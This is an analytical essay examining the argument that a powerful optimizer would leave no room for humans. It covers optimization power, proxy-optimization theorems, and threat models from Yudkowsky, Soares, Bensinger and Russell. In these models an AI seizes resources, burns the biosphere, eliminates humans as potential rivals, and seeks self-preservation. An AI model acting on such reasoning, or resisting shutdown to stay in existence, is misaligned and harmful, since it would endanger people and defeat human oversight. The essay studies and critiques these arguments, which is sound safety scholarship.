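# The argument that optimized outcomes in vast state spaces rarely leave room for humans

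## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence sometimes reason from the number of ways the world could be. They argue that a powerful enough AI system would push the world into the small set of conditions that score best by whatever standard the system applies. Humans can also live only in a small set of conditions. Because matter can be arranged in so many ways, the two sets will almost never overlap by luck, so they conclude that humanity will die out unless the system's standard makes some provision for humans.

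The ideas behind the argument go back to essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published online in 2007 and 2008. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the argument's conclusion in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call human extinction overwhelmingly the more likely result of building smarter-than-human AI, but they base this on how an AI would use resources, not on a count of possibilities.

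### States, orderings and measures

A state is a full description of a situation at a chosen level of detail. For a chess game, it is the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. For the whole world, it is in principle the arrangement of all matter. The outcome space is the set of all states the world could end up in, and its size depends heavily on the level of detail. Three lamps have eight possible states if each is described only as on or off, but more than anyone could write down if they are described atom by atom.

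A preference ordering ranks the states from worst to best, allowing ties. Unlike a list of scores, it does not specify how much better one state is than another. The ordering does not have to exist in a mind. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "optimization process" partly to include natural selection, which has no mind. An optimizer, in this broad sense, is anything that reliably moves the world up some ordering, and its target is the set of states at the top.

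Calling a target small requires a measure, which is a rule for assigning sizes to sets of states. For a finite outcome space, the obvious choice is the uniform measure, which counts states and gives each the same weight. Counting doesn't work when the states form a continuum, such as the possible positions of a planet, because even a narrow band of positions contains infinitely many. Sets are then measured by volume instead. By convention the whole outcome space has size 1, so the size of any set is its share of the whole.

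Yudkowsky's September 2008 essay *Optimization* illustrates the idea with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange that many atoms make a car of any kind. Even among running vehicles, most are worse than the Corolla from a driver's point of view. For example, shuffling the parts of the air conditioner almost always produces a recognizable car with no working air conditioner. The Corolla is not optimal, since a few arrangements would be faster, safer or cheaper to run, but only a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements are at least as good.

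### Optimization power

From these pieces Yudkowsky built a number. Take the state that actually came about. Collect every state that ranks at least as high in the optimizer's ordering. Find the share of the outcome space that this collection takes up. The optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share, in bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ μ({y : y ranks at least as high as x})

Here x is the state achieved and μ is the measure, with the whole outcome space at size 1. Suppose the eight states of the three lamps are ranked with no ties. Two of the eight rank at least as high as the second-best state, a share of one quarter, so reaching that state counts as 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review by MacDermott of ways to quantify optimization, gives the same example. Reaching the best state counts as 3 bits, and reaching the worst counts as 0 because every state ranks at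 least as high. Each further bit halves the set of states that would have done at least as well, so 20 bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

A coarse ordering limits how many bits an optimizer can score. If the ordering depends only on whether the first lamp is on, four of the eight states tie for best, and no optimizer can score more than one bit, whatever it does to the other two lamps.

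The definition needs both an ordering of outcomes and a measure over them, and the ordering doesn't determine the measure. Ranking the eight lamp states, for example, doesn't settle how much weight each one should carry. *Measuring Optimization Power*, the October 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky returns to the definition, lists the measure as a separate requirement. One way to supply it is to count states. Another, which MacDermott's review adopts, is to use the default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the various outcomes if the optimizer did not act. With that measure, a result of 2 bits means there was a one-in-four chance of an outcome at least this good anyway. If the lamps already had a probability of one half of ending up in one of the two best states, then reaching the second-best state is worth 1 bit by the default distribution but 2 bits by counting. Yudkowsky's essay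 contains both readings. It counts states when it states the definition, and a little later it refers to the improbability of the result in the absence of optimization. The two measures give the same number when the default distribution is uniform.

The ordering also needs independent justification. Any sequence of thirty coin flips ranks first in an ordering that prefers exactly that sequence, so without such justification anyone could credit the coin with thirty bits of optimization. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the ordering from part of the evidence and then using it to predict the rest. Assuming an optimizer is justified only if it improves predictions of later events by enough to outweigh the complexity the assumption adds.

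Optimization power measures the result, not the effort behind it. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader imagines two buttons, one that delivers the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. By this definition, pressing the first shows vastly more optimization power, although both take the same effort to press. Yudkowsky reserves "intelligence" for something closer to efficiency, meaning optimization power relative to the resources used.

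In the 2008 account, Yudkowsky also imagines a single switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of disorder from it. By the second law of thermodynamics, that disorder has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space, where nobody minds about it. He suggests that optimization in general moves disorder out of the variables that matter to the ordering and into the residual ones. Which variables matter depends on whose ordering it is, so human beings, who are the whole point for a person, might be among the residue for an optimizer with a different ordering.

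### The argument in four steps

Written out with these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. A strong optimizer brings about a state in its target, and the target is a tiny share of the outcome space.
2. Humans are alive in only a tiny share of the outcome space.
3. Unless the target mentions humans, it is unrelated to their survival: humans are alive in no larger a share of the target than of the outcome space as a whole.
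4. So a strong optimizer whose target does not mention humans will almost never leave any of them alive.

Much of step 1 follows from the definition, since exerting many bits of optimization power means landing in a small share of the outcome space. The factual part is that some future system will be that strong. The entry *Optimization* in the wiki of Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, similarly defines optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space, though it notes that researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. The step does not require anyone to foresee how the optimizer will get there. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. A spectator who cannot guess its next move can still predict with some confidence that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for it.

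The usual support for step 2 is an observation by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which Yudkowsky quoted at the start of *Optimization*, that however many ways there are of being alive, there are "vastly more ways of being dead." Dawkins was writing about organisms, and step 2 extends his point to their surroundings. Besides a working body, a human needs breathable air, a narrow range of temperatures, water and food to live, and most arrangements of the planet's matter supply none of these.

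Step 3 is the independence assumption. With T for the target and H for the set of states in which humans are alive, it reads:

μ(T and H) / μ(T) ≤ μ(H)

The left side is the share of the target in which humans survive. If the two sides are equal, target and survival are statistically independent. If the left side is smaller, reaching the target lowers the chance that humans survive, and the conclusion follows even more easily. The assumption rules out the case where reaching the target makes survival more likely than it would be in a state drawn at random. A target "mentions" humans if the ordering ranks some states above others because of what happens to people in them.

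The argument fails without this step, because we can't infer how much two sets overlap from the fact that both are small. The states in which a particular lottery ticket wins are very rare, and so are the states in which its owner collects the jackpot, yet they are very nearly the same states. Two sets that each contain one state in a million can also have no overlap at all, so we need some further fact about how they are related.

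The inference from step 3 to step 4 also treats a share of states as a probability. If humans are alive in one millionth of the target states, this inference implies that their chance of survival is one in a million, as though the world's final state were picked uniformly at random from the target.

### A world of sixty switches

Suppose a toy world consists of sixty switches, each either up or down, and every combination of settings is a possible outcome. An optimizer's target requires particular positions for thirty of the switches and ignores the rest. Humans survive only if twenty of the other thirty, representing conditions such as air, temperature and food, are also in particular positions. The last ten switches affect neither the target nor human survival.

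| Set of states | Switches in fixed positions | Number of states | Share of all states |
|--|--|--|--|
| All states | 0 | 2^60, about 1.15 billion billion | 1 |
| The target | 30 | 2^30, about 1.07 billion | 2^-30, about one in a billion |
| Humans survive | 20 | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 2^-20, about one in a million |
| Both at once | 50 | 2^10, or 1,024 | 2^-50, about one in a million billion |

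An optimizer that reaches its target has exerted 30 bits of optimization power by the uniform measure. The target contains 2^30 states, or about 1.07 billion, and humans are alive in 1,024 of them. If every state in the target is equally likely, the chance that humans survive is 1,024 divided by 2^30, which is 2^-20, or about one in a million.

Once the optimizer has succeeded, its thirty switches are set, so human survival depends only on whether the other twenty are also set the right way. The bottom row of the table gives a different probability, one in a million billion, which is the chance that a state drawn from the whole outcome space would satisfy both the optimizer and the humans.

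One in a million is also the share of all states in which humans survive, so the 30 bits of optimization have not changed their odds. Their chance would still be 2^-20 if a much stronger optimizer had a target that fixed all forty of the switches that do not matter to humans, or if there were no optimizer and sixty coin flips determined the state. The size of the target cancels out of the calculation because the example builds in the independence assumption by giving the optimizer and the humans separate switches.

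The odds can change if the two sets of switches overlap. Suppose the target's thirty switches include five of the twenty that humans need. If the target sets all five as humans need them, the other fifteen are left to chance and the odds of survival rise to 2^-15, about one in thirty-three thousand. If it sets even one of the five the other way, nobody survives. If a coin flip decided each of the target's settings, there would be one chance in thirty-two that all five were right, so the average chance of survival over such targets would be 2^-5 times 2^-15, or 2^-20, the same as with no overlap. Overlap therefore helps humans on average only if something makes the target's settings agree with theirs. A target that fixed all twenty switches as humans need them would make their survival certain, and the exception for targets that mention humans covers this case.

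Even if optimization leaves the odds where they were, people can find the argument alarming because all twenty switches are in the right positions in today's world. A random draw would produce that arrangement once in a million tries, but today's world wasn't drawn at random. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Optimization* about creationists, who are right that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit but forget that natural selection keeps the changes that work and builds on them over billions of years. Living things and their surroundings fit each other because of that long history, and people have since added farms, houses and medicine.

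The toy calculation replaces that inherited position with a new random draw. Humans are alive now, but their chance of surviving the draw is one in a million. The entire drop in probability comes from assuming that a fair coin flip resets each of the thirty switches outside the target. Other ways of weighting the same states give different probabilities, but under the uniform measure the argument's conclusion holds exactly.

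### Outcomes, goals and plans

Some writers who make the argument count outcomes, meaning states of the world, as this section has so far. Others count the goals an AI system might have or the plans it might carry out. These counts can differ by enormous factors. In the switch world, "every switch up" and "the first switch up" are goals of about equal length, so they carry similar weight in a count of goals, but exactly one state satisfies "every switch up" and 2^59 states satisfy "the first switch up". A thousand routes to the same final state are a thousand plans but one outcome. Showing that most outcomes, most goals or most plans are fatal to humans therefore does not show the same for the other two without a further argument.

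The Corolla and the Dawkins line are about outcomes, as is an earlier thought experiment in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, a device resets time until a specified outcome occurs, so its user gets an outcome that meets the specification but is quite possibly horrible.

*Random utility function*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, defines a probability distribution over goals. It represents each goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is by some standard. Every utility function is written as a computer program, and one is drawn at random, with a function U given the weight 2^-K(U), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. This is a simplicity prior, in which each extra bit of program length halves the weight. The entry allows for changes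 to this procedure, for instance to stop nearly all the weight from going to extremely simple programs, or to leave out goals that nobody could feasibly pursue. The claim is that the best attainable outcome for a goal drawn in this way has, with very high probability, almost no value. This claim is about how good the outcome is and doesn't explicitly address whether any humans are left.

Arbital distinguishes this from a random goal that gives every distinguishable outcome its own independent random score between 0 and 1. The distinction matters for the four-step argument. If the scores are independent and come from the same distribution, every outcome is equally likely to score highest, so the goal's favourite outcome is a uniform draw from the outcome space. In the sixty-switch example, that outcome would include living humans with probability 2^-20. For goals of this type, counting goals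 would give the same result as counting outcomes. But Arbital excludes them on the ground that no agent could feasibly optimize for a goal with no pattern. The remaining goals have short descriptions, and their favourite outcomes are not a uniform sample of the outcome space.

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger makes the argument about plans, which he defines as sequences of actions that push the world towards some state that is hard to reach. He considers a plan drawn at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would succeed at a hard task, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain as software. Bensinger claims that carrying out the plan would, with very high probability, kill all humans. He allows that some successful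 plans are harmless but holds that the vast majority are not.

Bensinger argues that success at the task makes human survival less likely, whereas the independence assumption treats the two as unrelated. A task that hard requires knowledge and technology that could also do a great deal of other damage. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats, and humans are both, since their bodies, food, water and air are usable matter and they could build a rival AI. The plan version of the argument also needs a premise about engineering that the outcome version does not need. To supply it, Bensinger argues that current machine learning is on course to produce systems that resemble randomly drawn plans more than they resemble the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans.

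When the argument moves from outcomes to plans, Yudkowsky's definition can still be applied. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he notes that someone who knows the likely consequences of each plan, and has a utility function rather than only a preference ordering, can ask what share of all possible plans has an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. The formula keeps the same form, but it now needs a measure on plans, which a measure on states does not provide.

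Short statements of the argument often move between these collections within a single sentence. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, describes a superintelligence as a powerful optimizer that pushes the world towards the state it prefers. In *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* it continues that if this preferred state, "like most possible configurations of atoms," does not involve humans, human life will eventually die out. The quoted claim that most configurations lack humans is about outcomes and is hard to dispute. But the preferred state depends on the system's goal, and counting configurations cannot by itself show whether the states favoured by the goals that AI systems actually acquire would also lack humans.

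## The case that an optimized world leaves humans out by default

Most defenders of the argument count things such as histories, plans or goals rather than possible states of the world, and they add reasons why a powerful AI system would use up what people need to stay alive. The conclusion depends on the counting more in some texts than in others, and very little in some of the later ones.

### Ignorance about the future

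The version of the argument closest to a pure count of states appears in a conversation between Yudkowsky and Aryeh Englander, which Bensinger reproduces in a footnote to the 2023 MIRI essay. Englander asked how Yudkowsky could be so sure of disaster when other informed people put the risk much lower. Yudkowsky replied that being unsure does not make the odds fifty-fifty, because a good outcome, like a rocket reaching the Moon, requires someone to know where they are steering. He said that the more fallible all arguments about the future seem, the more one should expect the Solar System to end up in a "randomized configuration," and that almost none of those configurations contain humans.

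He called this an intuition pump, not a fully valid argument. It shifts the burden of proof, so anyone who expects humans to survive has to name something that will keep the world fit for them. Englander objected that some rival theories deny that building AI resembles launching a rocket, so giving them any credence should lower the estimate. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could get a flying machine past basic obstacles by recruiting more optimists. That is a fair warning against averaging in every hopeful opinion, but it doesn't justify the uniform measure. Someone who knows nothing about rockets would still expect an unlaunched rocket to be on its pad tomorrow. Likewise, we can know little about AI and still know a good deal about the planet, including that people already live on it.

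MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, claims that most goals a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at all mental work) might have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world such an AI could try to produce would be incompatible with human life. It makes these claims to counter the inference that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones because nobody can predict the details. It compares that inference to giving a lottery ticket an even chance because it either wins or loses. *The Problem* specifies no measure over the goals or the states, and its argument rests mainly on the causal reasons it lists before making these claims.

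MIRI's staff wrote *The Problem* independently of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which also uses the lottery and pairs it with a comparison from physics. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will go, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt, because "we know where almost all paths lead." Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the passage from the book's introduction.

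A system needs something to drive it along a path. Without a spark, a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can sit unchanged in a bottle for years at room temperature, although far more arrangements of the same atoms, with the same total energy, are steam. Similarly, we can predict little from the fact that most arrangements of the Earth's matter contain no people until some process starts rearranging that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares take that process to be the AI, and they need separate reasons to think it would disturb the parts people depend on.

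### Histories that physics makes likely

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, ordinary physics supplies the process. Yudkowsky calls the wish-granting device an Outcome Pump. Its user can set a different probability of a time reset for each outcome. If the device resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1. In general, the probability of a course of events h changes as follows:

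P′(h) ∝ P(h) × (1 − r(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of h without the device and r(h) is the probability of a reset after it. The device therefore samples histories rather than states, and it starts from the default distribution, so it doesn't assume that every state is equally likely. If the user asks for something too improbable, the time machine breaks down before the wish comes true. Suppose it broke down once in a billion runs. A breakdown would then usually happen before any outcome much rarer than that, which would limit the device to about 30 bits of optimization power, measured against the default distribution.

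In the story, a person in a wheelchair uses the device to try to get their elderly mother out of a burning building. The device takes no instructions in English, so the user identifies the mother's body with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Pressing the device's regret button makes a reset almost certain, but a burning beam falls and crushes the user before they can press it.

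Yudkowsky argues that a human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building because people overlook options they rate so badly. To exclude all such options, the user would have to specify how to weigh the mother's life against her health, her state of mind, the family dog and many other things. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," and a description of that morality would be finite but long. In a 2024 preface, he explains that the essay is about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much it takes to make a superintelligence want the right things. He does not claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand those values.

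Because the device draws on likely histories, a mild wish is much safer than it would be if the device drew uniformly from all possible outcomes. Suppose the ordinary chance that a firefighter carries the mother fifty metres away is one in a hundred, and the chance that an explosion throws her a hundred metres is one in a million. If the device accepted any outcome that put her outside, the firefighter would be 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than the firefighter only if the wish favours a hundred metres over fifty by a factor of more than 10,000. Yudkowsky's example of a graded wish, for a machine that spits out money, favours $100 over $10 by a factor of ten.

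So the danger in the story comes from how hard the device pushes on distance. Yudkowsky notes that with a stronger push, a nuclear weapon would serve the wish better than a gas explosion, and flinging her out of the Solar System would serve it better still. In nearly all likely histories, people in general survive the day. In the sixty-switch world, the device would not touch the twenty switches that humans need unless moving them helped to grant the wish.

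### Plans that succeed at something very hard

Bensinger's random plan also assumes success, but its length-based weights don't reflect what physics or people would ordinarily do. He gives no formula for the weights, though the natural reading is that shorter plans count for more. If each extra bit halves the weight, adding a step that takes 20 bits to write, such as an instruction to seize more resources, cuts a plan's weight by a factor of about a million. Such plans would make up most of the successful ones only if they succeeded more than a million times as often as plans without that step.

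That is conceivable for a task as hard as inventing fast whole-brain emulation, where almost every random plan would fail. Caution also makes an instruction longer, since telling a system to build as many computers as possible takes fewer words than also specifying where to stop and what counts as a person. Bensinger calculates neither effect, so his claim that the vast majority of successful plans are lethal is a judgement about how the two effects balance.

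Bensinger locates the danger in the task itself, rather than in self-awareness or some murky property of agents. He suggests this is counterintuitive because humans, who have overlapping values and ways of thinking, made nearly all the impressive plans anyone has met. The MIRI essay concedes in a footnote that neither random plans nor the plans of a civilization of geniuses are a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems. The random plan is there to remove a familiar reassurance, since everyday plans seem safe either because they are weak or because human brains produced them. Bensinger doubts that training on human writing restores this reassurance. He argues that a program can predict people without working like a person, just as a weather model need not be a cloud.

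He does not think the problem is unsolvable. A safe system would need machinery that draws from a much narrower set of plans, which are powerful enough for at least one task that saves the world but far less dangerous than the plans outside that set. He says nobody yet knows how to build that machinery.

### Goals with one part missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky removes one component of human value and imagines a mind that optimizes the rest. Without boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, the mind replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. If the mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the real events those feelings are about, it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. If it places no value on experience, it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, although Yudkowsky says he isn't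 sure such a mind is possible. He claims that human value has more than one component whose loss alone would empty the future of value, but he doesn't claim this of every component.

The essay's only claim about proportions concerns the "vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers", meaning agents that always choose whatever has the highest average utility. Yudkowsky holds that most of them would explore only as much as is useful and then repeat the best option they had found. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, for instance, has reason to try several of them, but little reason to leave the best one after identifying it. Human boredom goes beyond this need to explore, and Yudkowsky attributes it to the particular way people evolved. The claim supports his view that a dislike of repetition is not common to all intelligent beings, but he does not estimate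 in the essay how likely an AI is to share all human values except one.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that valuable things come about because something that values them acts to create them. A later theorem about omitted features gives this idea a mathematical form. If nothing that shapes the future wants novelty or love, he sees no reason why either should appear. He would welcome a galactic civilization of strange beings with pursuits he could never understand, but he thinks even that would have to grow out of human values that favour it.

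In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the example of an AI that lacks only a taste for novelty. They call it implausible as a forecast, because engineers skilled enough to give an AI every other human value could almost surely keep it from acting until they had finished. They now use the example only to show that an AI with mostly humane drives need not produce a mostly good future.

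They also argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and sketch seven ways in which an AI might care slightly and still get it wrong. In one, it grants every human wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. In another, it governs people by the values of the 2020s even after people outgrow those values. In a third, it builds a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous animal. But people survive in at least four of the seven. A world can lose most of its possible value with billions of people still in it, so the fragility of value does not by itself imply extinction.

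### Humans as a means to something else

An AI that didn't value people for their own sake might still keep them if they were the best means to something it did value. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber expected an AI with a taste for simplicity to love humans because they are good at finding simple explanations. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* with the example of an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies have left-right symmetry, and people manufacture millions of symmetrical wheels. But the same atoms could form more symmetrical objects, or factories that make such objects faster.

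Suppose the AI's notion of symmetry were so peculiar that only humans could satisfy it. Clones of the most symmetrical person would then score higher than the present population, and storing them using few resources would allow for more of them than letting them live freely. Chickens are a similar case. They are still the most efficient source of eggs, but farmers have bred them to lay faster and often keep them in miserable conditions.

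An optimizer picks the best outcome it can reach rather than a random one, so a single arrangement that serves its goal better than humans do is enough to displace them. A vast space of outcomes offers many candidates. Suppose ten million independent alternatives each had one chance in a million of serving some goal better than people do. The chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 22,000. Real alternatives are not independent and nobody knows their odds, but the more ways there are to arrange matter, the less likely it is that people are the best arrangement for a goal unrelated to them. The argument loses its force for modest goals that many arrangements satisfy completely, because replacing people would then gain the optimizer nothing.

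### What an indifferent system would gain

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares asks why an AI that is wholly indifferent to humanity and to sentient life in general would not leave people alone.

One reason is that an AI indifferent to humans could burn the biosphere for energy. Soares recalls, without having redone the calculation for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. Extra energy early on could speed up the AI's thinking or its space probes, allowing the probes to reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. Soares argues that the AI would gain from burning the biosphere as long as this released more energy than it used, even if the gain was small compared with the energy available from the Sun, because the AI could use both sources.

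The AI could also kill people without touching them, for example by surrounding the Sun with energy collectors or taking it apart, which would freeze the Earth. MIRI staff describe a nearer danger, in which self-replicating machinery multiplies so fast that its waste products and heat make the planet uninhabitable within a few months. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

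Like Bensinger, Soares counts people as a threat to the AI because they could build a rival system. He thinks taking humanity apart would be easier than watching everyone closely enough to prevent this or making all the AI's infrastructure robust against the rival.

MIRI's staff argue that comparative advantage would not protect humans. According to this economic theory, even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one, but they say this does not hold when the stronger party has more to gain from overpowering the other. They cite horses, whose numbers collapsed after people invented the car. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would rearrange human atoms into a better trading partner. The remaining horses survive largely because some people like having them around, and he grants that an AI that felt similarly about humans would not kill humans.

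These reasons replace the independence assumption with specific ways an AI could change the air, the temperature or the food supply in a world where people are already alive. They do not require survival to be as rare in the AI's target as it is among all arrangements of matter. But they do assume that the AI is indifferent to people, as Soares says openly. He believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as fully aligning it with human interests. In the discussion below the essay, he grants that an AI is moderately likely to care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an optimized imitation of them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replies there that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a faint preference could be enough to save them.

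The 2025 book tries to support the premise of indifference with an account of how companies make AI systems, which Kraus (2025) summarizes in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Engineers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can read, so they can't choose a system's goals directly. Natural selection favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, yet it produced people who crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training for helpfulness to go astray in a similar way and leave an AI with "strange alien purposes" that it would fulfil most efficiently without people. Their argument therefore concerns the range of goals that training might produce, and the training process determines how likely each goal is. The book doesn't estimate these likelihoods beyond predicting that concern for people will rarely result. Kraus considers the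 thesis unproven and points out that natural selection, unlike AI training, had no engineers who could pause it and check its progress.

### Removing the counts or the causes

We can see what the counting contributes to each text by removing it, then restoring it and removing the causal reasons instead.

| Text | What remains without the counting | What remains without the causal reasons |
|--|--|--|
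| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* | Examples of harmful shortcuts, without the claim that the possible shortcuts are too many to list | Nearly everything, since no step relies on the device needing resources or fearing rivals |
| *Value is Fragile* | Nearly everything except the support for the claim that boredom is not universal | Descriptions of bleak futures, with no reason to think the missing values would stay missing |
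| Bensinger's essay for MIRI | The claim that plans for very hard tasks benefit from seizing resources and removing threats | No reason to think that success goes together with killing people |
| *But why would the AI kill us?* | Everything | Nothing |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its supplement | The account of training, the uses an AI would have for matter and energy, and the threat of a rival | The lottery and the ice cube, and the claim that few ways of caring about people turn out well |

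Bensinger's case shows that counting possibilities alone can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on which possibilities someone counts. Nearly all random states of the Solar System lack humans, which suggests extinction, but most random plans would accomplish nothing and leave people unaffected. Lethal plans are the majority only among those that succeed at something extremely hard, and only the causal reasons explain why.

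The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* describes two claims as relatively central: that people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. Neither requires counting the world's possible states, but the second relies on counting goals, because part of the support for it is a list of the many ways of caring that fall outside a narrow target. As critics of counting arguments insist, a long list of alternatives is little evidence of how often training would produce one of them. Soares can explain what an indifferent AI would do with the Earth without counting anything, but he still needs grounds for expecting the AI to be indifferent.

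## The case from scarce resources

Soares's claim that an indifferent AI would use up the resources people live on has a counterpart in the mathematics of optimization. When everything draws on one limited budget, an optimizer can score higher on its objective by taking resources away from whatever the objective leaves out. The proof doesn't require a measure over outcomes, because it only compares the optimizer's final state with one slightly different state.

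### Variables the objective ignores

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described a system that optimizes a function of n variables while its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values," and the outcome may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

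Russell was replying to Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, in which Jaron Lanier argued that fear of self-directed algorithms distracts from the machines that would do the physical damage, such as cheap assassination drones. Russell worried instead about the quality of a system's decisions. In the longer passage that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces, he adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

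Russell limited his claim with the word "often", and an optimizer has no reason to change a variable unconnected to its objective. A factory manager paid only for output may dump waste in the river because treating it costs money, but gains nothing by repainting the front door. Likewise, the optimizer in the sixty-switch world has a target that concerns thirty switches, so it has no reason to disturb the twenty other switches that humans need.

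Scarcity connects the optimizer's goal to human survival, even when the two depend on different switches. Suppose each switch needs one unit of power to stay in its required position and slips without it. If there are only thirty units, the optimizer needs all of them for its own switches, and the humans who were alive at the start are certain to die. If there are fifty, both sets of switches can stay in place.

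### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a theorem. They describe the world by L features, each a number, and assume that people want more of every one. A true utility function U ranks states by what people actually value, and it rises whenever any feature rises. Two limits apply to a state s:

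C(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every feature i

C is a cost function, which also rises with every feature. The number bᵢ is the lower bound of feature i.

People cannot write down everything they value, so they give the optimizer a proxy, a simplified objective that depends on only some of the features. The proxy rises with each feature it includes. The others are the unmentioned features. The optimizer then moves the world step by step through affordable states until the proxy is as high as it can go. If the world settles into a final state s\*, the theorem gives

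s\*ₖ = bₖ for every unmentioned feature k

If the final state left a feature the proxy omits above its lower bound, the optimizer could reduce that feature slightly without affecting the proxy. It could then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy. The original state therefore could not have been optimal. The same argument applies to every omitted feature, so all of them must be at their lower bounds in the optimal state.

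This replaces the independence assumption with a much stronger one. In the sixty-switch example, humans survived in one millionth of the target states. If human survival is instead an unmentioned feature whose minimum is death, humans survive in none of them, however common survival is across the whole outcome space.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and a cap of 100 on the sum of their squares represents users' finite attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. In their simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls.

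Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16, and no feature can fall below zero. The system can first use up spare attention, then trade away some diversity and well-being until all four features are at 5. The total is now 20, the highest possible. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

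Minimizing a feature does not always make the outcome bad, though. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the end state in their theorem "may not even be suboptimal." In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example where it is optimal. Two features, x and y, can sum to at most 5, and true utility is x + 2y. Optimizing a proxy that includes only y drives x to its minimum, which also maximizes true utility, because a unit of y counts the same toward the limit as a unit of x and is worth twice as much. Concluding that the result is bad therefore requires a premise about value, in addition to the premise that the optimizer minimizes what the proxy leaves out.

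### When the loss outweighs the gain

Neth's main example also has two features, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, both features have a lower bound of zero, and the cost constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each further unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so a balanced world reaches a given total with the fewest resources. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32. If the proxy is x alone, the optimizer ends with y at 0 and x at log₂ 19, or about 4.25.

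Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. True utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2), even though the optimizer has eliminated y. The path also matters, and Neth doesn't specify it. The table shows an optimizer that starts at (3, 3) and reduces y only when the resource limit requires it.

| Stage | x | y | True utility |
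|--|--|--|--|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Back to the starting value | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Most of y gone | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Gaining the last quarter unit of x means giving up two units of y. An optimizer starting from (2, 2) would also pass through (4, 2), so true utility would rise from 4 to 6 and then lose most of that gain.

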